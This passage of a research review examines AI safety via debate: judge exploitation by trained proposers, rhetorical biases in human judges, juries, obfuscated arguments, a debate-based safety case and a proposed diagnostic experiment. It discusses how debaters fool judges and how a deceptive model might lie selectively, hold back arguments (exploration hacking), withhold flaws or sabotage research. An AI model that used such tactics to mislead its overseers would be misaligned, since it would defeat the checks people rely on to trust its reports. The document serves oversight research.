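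These results don't necessarily contradict Kenton and colleagues. Over long training, a proposer can learn to get past a fixed critic, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-N may not have optimised the proposer enough for a stronger critic to help.

The effect of a stronger critique also varied between questions. It helped on half of the ten programming questions, apparently because the better critiques gave a specific case in which the program failed. It hurt on at least one other question, where even the best critic couldn't find such a case.

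One of the published examples shows how loosely the judge checked these cases. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a network. The critique tested it on a network with a centre and two endpoints. From the centre, the first step reaches one endpoint. Each trip back through the centre then takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other endpoint, so the walk needs two such trips on average and five steps in total. The program's formula wrongly gives six, but the critique that completely convinced the judge also had the wrong answer, four. The judge reached the correct verdict without noticing this mistake, and a critic could presumably use a similar mistake against a correct program.

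### Rhetoric and human judges

People make systematic errors too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't seen. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had access to the same facts and were told not to invent any. Participants earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

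In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique, such as repeating an early impression, writing at greater length, using fallacies like false dilemmas, or using technical language to make its points sound more impressive. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because each had too few readers. Ordinary rhetoric could have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models.

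Speaking order may have mattered even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. This means they sided with the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%). But there were only four stories, and every debate about a given story used the same speaking order, so some of the gap between 63% and 41% may come from the stories themselves.

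Afterwards, only 30% of participants could say which side had used a manipulative style. Those who could were less likely to have believed that side (48%, against 63% of the others). Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Paying attention to physical evidence may help, but careful readers may do this anyway.

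### Does a bias that both sides can use cancel out?

If both debaters know that a judge likes technical language, both can use it. Suppose a judge scores each side, the honest side's evidence is worth one point more, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of one point. The table shows what happens when both sides add rhetoric.

| Effect of rhetoric on the scores | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
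| None | 84% |
| Adds exactly two points to each side | 84% |
| Adds two points to each side on average, but varies independently with a standard deviation of one point | 72% |
| Adds half a point more to the dishonest side | 69% |
| Adds two points more to the dishonest side | 16% |

The bias cancels out completely only if both sides always gain equally from it. If the gain varies from debate to debate, it acts as noise and pulls accuracy towards 50%. Accuracy falls below 50% only if the dishonest side's extra gain from the bias is larger than the honest side's advantage from the evidence.

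Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time, so their results can't show which row is closest to a debate where both sides are manipulated. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against copies of themselves. Both sides could exploit the same judge, but the judge still became slightly more accurate. In that case, any advantage the dishonest side gained from rhetoric was smaller than the benefit of better evidence.

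There is less reason to expect biases to cancel out when one player proposes and the other always criticises. If harsh criticism sways a judge too easily, the bias always helps the critic and distorts the verdicts, as it did for Wells and colleagues. It can still partly cancel out when training compares several solutions to the same problem, because the critic attacks all of them.

### Proposed remedies

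Word limits have the most direct experimental support of any remedy, though that support, from Kenton and colleagues, covers only mathematics. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such rules would solve the problem or just lead to subtler exploitation. Liu and colleagues propose that judges fill in a checklist on evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments before deciding. Checklists have made courtroom judges more consistent, but they didn't test them on debates.

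#### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

Geoffrey Irving, writing for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, proposed a more theoretical remedy. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that picks out up to 1% of all questions and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of answers that people might be getting wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument.

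The difficulty is deciding what the 1% is a share of. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer towards strange, rare questions that people usually get wrong. The 1% limit would then give no protection. Measuring errors on the questions debaters ask would avoid this, but people may be wrong about far more than 1% of those.

A commenter raised the opposite worry, that Bob might become too powerful. If there are a million possible questions, he can replace 10,000 answers, and these might include every answer that matters to Alice's claim. She would then lose even if she was right. Irving suggested raising the permitted share until it starts to prevent useful work and then lowering it slightly. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

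#### Juries

Replacing one judge with several could help if the judges make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that diverse juries could make exploitation harder. Carro and colleagues also found that voting helped people but not panels of language models, but this doesn't test the argument because the debaters hadn't trained against the jury.

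A jury can also be less accurate than a single judge. If seven judges make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. But if a debater has lowered each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Judges that have learned from similar data are also unlikely to make independent errors.

Zhou tested a jury of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. Before the proposer was trained, the jury accepted 44% of the wrong answers. After the proposer had trained against just one of the judges, the jury accepted 55%, so much of what had fooled one judge also fooled the others. When Zhou trained the proposer against the whole jury, it accepted 73%. These experiments had no critic, so they don't show how a jury would do in a debate.

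#### Making the judge answer first

Zhou had much more success changing how a single judge works. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the proposer's answer in both cases, but under the first instruction it let that answer influence its own calculation. Training on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposer's answer also prevented the exploitation from developing.

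This fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped only judges who checked its claims themselves. But committing to an answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou found that doing so helped larger judges but made the smallest one easier to fool, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method is therefore least useful on questions the judge can't answer alone, which are the ones debate is meant for.

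## What can be inferred about real capability gaps

Nobody has tested debate with systems far more capable than their judges on questions that people can't answer, because nobody could check the answers. Any prediction about that case has to extrapolate. Pessimists extrapolate from the proofs about undetectable falsehoods, and optimists from the experimental trend in which better debaters made judges more accurate.

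### The pessimistic inference

The pessimist's argument has five premises:

1. Some falsehoods are too hard for the judge to check.
2. Questions that matter contain such falsehoods, or let a debater build them into its argument.
3. Training will lead models to use them.
4. An equally capable opponent can't expose them.
5. The judge won't simply discount what it can't check.

If all five are true, stronger debaters will be able to get judges to accept false conclusions.

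#### Falsehoods that are too hard to check

Nobody has proved that the cryptographers' problems are hard, but the premise doesn't depend on such a proof because it concerns a particular judge with limited time. A person with one afternoon can't check a 1,000-step argument in a field she doesn't know, whether or not P equals NP. The lack of proof matters more for the opponent, which may have as much computing power as the debater it is answering.

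#### Who chooses the question and who chooses the argument

People may rarely ask questions that every weak judge fails on. If such questions made up 1% of ordinary questions, a test of 300 random questions would include about three of them, and a judge who guessed on those three would lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

But this average is misleading if a dishonest system can decide when to lie. It could answer 99% of questions honestly and lie only on the 1% where nobody can catch it. An AI agent that plans its own research also chooses many of the questions it answers.

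Even when people choose every question, the debater usually chooses how to argue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debater can break an easy question into hard sub-claims. Similarly, buyers of rigged CDOs only wanted to know what the product was worth, but the seller chose which assets went into it. The pessimistic case therefore holds if many false answers have a plausible argument with a well-hidden flaw, even if hard questions are rare.

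Designers can take some of this freedom away. Zuckerman's fixed diagram limited the CDO seller in this way, and Li and colleagues make a debater lose if its argument depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence. They consider this rule natural when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement, since people should distrust arguments with that kind of dependence anyway. The rule is less natural for a long proof or a large program, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

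#### Whether training finds such arguments

The models in the training experiments learned cruder methods than carefully obfuscated arguments, such as inventing comments from the judge. Training reinforces only what a model already does occasionally, and such an argument may be too elaborate for a model to produce by chance.

A model can produce an argument with a hidden flaw without planning to. A programmer who crams a whole task into one tangled function has probably written some bugs without knowing where they are, and a model that writes long arguments will make mistakes too. If the model wins whenever nobody finds the mistake, training will favour the kinds of argument in which mistakes are hard to find. Crude tricks will probably appear first because they are easier to stumble on, so developers who have eliminated them don't yet know whether subtler ones will follow.

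#### Whether the opponent can expose them

The opponent is often a copy of the debater, so it improves at the same rate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. It isn't clear which effect will be stronger as models improve.

A debater as able as its opponent can still miss a flaw if planting it is much easier than finding it, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring the product. Here the pessimistic argument does require a problem that is hard on average, and it also assumes that ordinary arguments can contain something like it. The physics debates suggest they can. But the debaters were people, and a current model might quickly find flaws they missed.

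In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is fragile, even without finding the flaw. But a fragile argument can have a true conclusion, so the judge still has to decide what to do with it.

#### Whether the judge discounts what it can't check

A judge who rejects every claim she can't check will miss some truths, but no such claim can deceive her. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for people reviewing a single model's answer. Reviewers accept a claim only if it passes a series of checks, and a false claim has a limited chance of passing each one. This limit has to hold whatever the model has said before, because its answers can influence what the reviewer asks next.

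People don't seem to be this strict of their own accord. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants could research each answer online, and afterwards they were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Nobody argued against the answers, though, and an opponent might have made participants more cautious.

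A strict judge also rejects some honest claims, because honest systems make claims that are hard to check too. Trusting only the most confident verdicts has a similar drawback. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but they discarded 72% of the verdicts.

How strict the judge should be depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose she gains G by accepting a true claim and loses L by accepting a false one. If a share p of the claims she can't check are true, accepting them pays on average when

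p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L/(G + L)

If accepting a false claim does nine times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, the judge should accept these claims as long as more than 90% of them are true. A system that lies in one such case out of twenty would meet this standard. Even a judge who reasons perfectly would then knowingly accept some lies, much as the judge in the prosecutor example knowingly convicted innocent people. If the system lies mainly when the stakes are highest, the average mistake will also do more harm than she assumed.

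### The optimistic inference

The optimist's argument has three premises:

1. In the experiments, debaters gained more from defending the truth as they became more persuasive.
2. This happened for a general reason, so it should also happen on other kinds of question.
3. It will continue when the gap is much wider and when the debaters intend to deceive.

#### How firm the trend is

The trend was clear in the story experiments but weak or absent when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Optimists can reply that, outside experiments that trained models against a judge, accuracy never clearly fell as evenly matched debaters improved.

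Evidence about persuasion without an opponent is less encouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were more persuasive than human persuaders but gained less from arguing for the truth. The truth helped persuaders only in conversation, and only with people who had been confident at the start. The paper suggests that the truth advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. This is consistent with the trend in debate, because Khan and colleagues found that the advantage shrank in consultancies while it grew in debates. The optimist's case therefore depends on having an opponent who makes a real effort.

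#### What causes the truth advantage

Optimists about debate think the truth is easier to defend because a lie has to conflict with some of the evidence, and an opponent can point out the conflict. If they are right, the side defending the truth should have an advantage on many kinds of question. Such an advantage could also have other causes.

A debater may argue better for what it believes, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found. A model that has read a story usually believes the correct answer, so an advantage from belief would look like an advantage from truth. If the model were confidently wrong, the same effect would help the falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also raises this possibility, and notes that developers could deliberately bias a model against the truth. Researchers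 could separate the effects of belief and truth by holding debates on questions where the debaters have false beliefs.

Another possible cause is the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only when debaters can give the judge verified evidence. A small experiment in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* complicates this. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about fictional continents after reading a page-long description of each continent. The judge couldn't see the description but could ask another model a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about it.

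When a third copy of Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates if the judge could ask no questions, 9.4% if it could ask two, 5.3% if it could ask five, and none of 39 debates if it could ask twenty. Judges that could ask only a few questions read too much into the replies. Sometimes the judge asked about an essentially true statement from the honest debater, got the answer "no", and stopped trusting that debater. At other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and sided with that debater.

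The 1.9% figure suggests that the correct answer can win a debate without any verified evidence. But the published results don't include how often the judge would have chosen correctly from the question and the two answers alone, and Llama may just be bad at lying.

Falsehoods may also sometimes have the advantage. Carro and colleagues asked panels of three model judges to discuss a debate they had read. When all three were copies of one model, a judge alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge alone in holding the wrong one. The truth did better in panels of different models, where the figures were 19% and 26%. The difference is hard to interpret because the researchers had told the judges what to believe beforehand.

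#### Which questions researchers can test

Researchers can score a debate only if they know the right answer, which usually means that a person or a program can check it. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and a computer can mark the programming problems and puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When an answer is this easy to verify, there is probably also a short, convincing argument for it, which gives the honest debater an advantage. Such an argument is less likely to exist for the questions where developers most need debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjects without an objective answer.

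The optimist can reply that researchers may know the answer to a question without being able to work it out. For example, they can plant an error in a proof, or hold debates about forecasts and wait to see which forecasts come true.

#### Wider gaps and models that intend to deceive

In the story experiments, the debaters probably helped the judge mainly by finding better quotations. Once both debaters find every relevant passage, they can become more persuasive only by other means, such as rhetoric, which may help a lie as much as the truth. The advantage of arguing for the truth could then level off or shrink. But harder questions usually have more evidence to find, so this limit may be a long way off.

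A model that intended to deceive would also be a harder test than the mostly honest models in these experiments. If it had to defend the truth, it could lose on purpose by keeping the best argument from the judge, however capable it was.

### How a safety case handles the gap

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al.) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one to two weeks, and then sends back a report. Developers reset the data centre after each job.

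Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
3. This share stays small in use, because developers keep training the agent through debates about its actual work.
4. So small a share of mistakes can't cause a disaster in this setting.

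To support the claim about correct answers, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, M, that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges to settle each final point. This would take an enormous amount of computation. Developers would have to show that the agent's answers nearly always match M's, and that M's answers are nearly always true. An obfuscated argument breaks the match, because a full search would expose the flaw but a single debate doesn't. If people share a systematic error, M itself gives the wrong answer.

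The safety case therefore needs explicit assumptions where the pessimist and the optimist disagree:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| No obfuscated arguments | False answers win because neither debater can find the flaw | The theory of prover-estimator debate; experiments still have to show whether such arguments arise |
| Stability | The protocol gives no answer to many questions | None |
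| Thorough exploration | Debaters avoid some winning arguments, so training never reinforces them | Early ideas |
| Good human input | Debaters exploit errors that people share | Proposed trial debates, including some on questions with known answers |
| Low stakes | A few well-chosen lies cause a disaster | A proposed analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The exploration assumption deals with models that hold back on purpose, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it. One proposed check is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count this as evidence that she hadn't been holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

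The low-stakes assumption deals with systems that save their lies for cases nobody can catch. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake does as much harm as possible. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a job and 0.1% of them are bad, that is about ten bad actions per job, so the company is safe only if sabotage would take many more. Safety also requires that the agent can't coordinate its lies across jobs. Buhl and colleagues concede that the assumption probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

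Debaters could also use a word in different senses in different sub-claims. A judge who sees only the last sub-claim wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. Li and colleagues' later protocol makes honesty the best policy on every question, not just on average, as long as the human judgements are correct. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

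### A test to separate three explanations

If judges become less accurate as debaters improve, the cause could be *hidden hardness*, where neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, or judge exploitation, where the judge makes a mistake it could have avoided. If accuracy stays high, debate may be in a *benign regime*, where the truth is easier to defend. But accuracy would also stay high if the test contained no well-hidden falsehoods, so experimenters need to plant some.

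They could do so as follows:

1. Write long arguments in pairs, one sound and one with a single flaw that only the experimenters know about. The judge must be able to recognise the flaw once someone points to it.
2. Have two strong debaters argue before a judge about whether each argument is sound.
3. Repeat the debates with a better judge, then with an honest debater who knows where the flaw is, and then with both changes.

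Half the arguments shown to a judge should be sound, so that a judge who trusts or rejects all of them scores 50%. Otherwise, deference can be mistaken for skill. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both people and models working alone. They suggest that participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

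The three explanations predict different results:

| | Hidden hardness | Judge exploitation | Benign regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as debaters improve | Falls towards 50% | Falls, perhaps far below 50% | Stays high or rises |
| Judge's confidence | About the same for sound and flawed arguments | High even when the judge is wrong | Higher when the judge is right |
| Effect of a better judge | Almost none | Large gain | Small gain at most |
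| Effect of a stronger honest debater | None until it can find the flaw, then a large gain | Small if the judge ignores correct objections | Some gain, if there is room for it |

Giving the honest debater the location of any flaw is a cleaner test than using a stronger model, because a stronger model might also be better at exploiting the judge. The judge should know that the debater has this information, so that it can treat the lack of a valid objection as evidence that the argument is sound.

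A better judge must also lack the flaws that the model has learned to exploit. When Zhou trained a model against a jury of three judges, a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%. Replacing a judge with a similar one may therefore leave the error in place. Making the judge write down its own answer first removed most of the exploitation in Zhou's experiments, but it wouldn't help with a flaw the judge can't find. Looking for contradictions might help human judges. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, people who based their verdict on inconsistencies sided with the manipulative debater 25% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only eight people judged this way.

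#### A worked example with invented numbers

Real debates would probably include all three cases. As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 debates, 500 are benign, 300 involve hidden hardness and 200 involve judge exploitation. Under ordinary debate, the judge is right in 95%, 50% and 20% of these cases respectively. A better judge is right in 90% of the exploitation cases, and an honest debater who knows where the flaw is raises accuracy to 95% in the hidden-hardness cases. The table shows the number of correct verdicts.

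| | Benign (500) | Hidden hardness (300) | Judge exploitation (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 475 | 150 | 40 | 665 |
| Better judge | 475 | 150 | 180 | 805 |
| Honest debater knows the flaw | 475 | 285 | 40 | 800 |
| Both changes | 475 | 285 | 180 | 940 |

The experimenters would see only the totals, so they would know from the first one that the judge was right 66.5% of the time but not why it failed. The better judge adds 140 correct verdicts and knowledge of the flaw adds 135. Chance alone would rarely change a total of this size by more than about 40, so both problems must be common. The two changes together add 275, exactly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they fix different debates. A larger combined gain would mean that some debates needed both changes, for example because the original judge ignored correct objections to hidden flaws.

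A deceptive model could distort the result by not reporting a flaw it had already found. This would look like hidden hardness, even if the experimenters told the model where the flaw was, because it would still not report it. To detect this, the experimenters could point out the flaw directly to the judge in some debates. If the judge then did much better than when only the model was told, the model was either withholding the flaw or explaining it badly.

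#### Whether suitable questions exist

There appears to be no published dataset of debates with planted obfuscated arguments. Building one is difficult because each flaw must be too hard for strong models to find but easy for the judge to recognise once shown it. Questions built on products of secret primes could meet both conditions, but they are unlike the questions people care about. Changing one step in an ordinary proof would produce a more natural argument, but a strong model might find the change at once.

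Geoffrey Irving said in 2025 that his team hoped to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, suggested asking whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another one. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. This would test how often true claims that rest on expert taste have stable arguments, but experimenters would still need planted flaws to test how often false claims have arguments whose flaw nobody can find.
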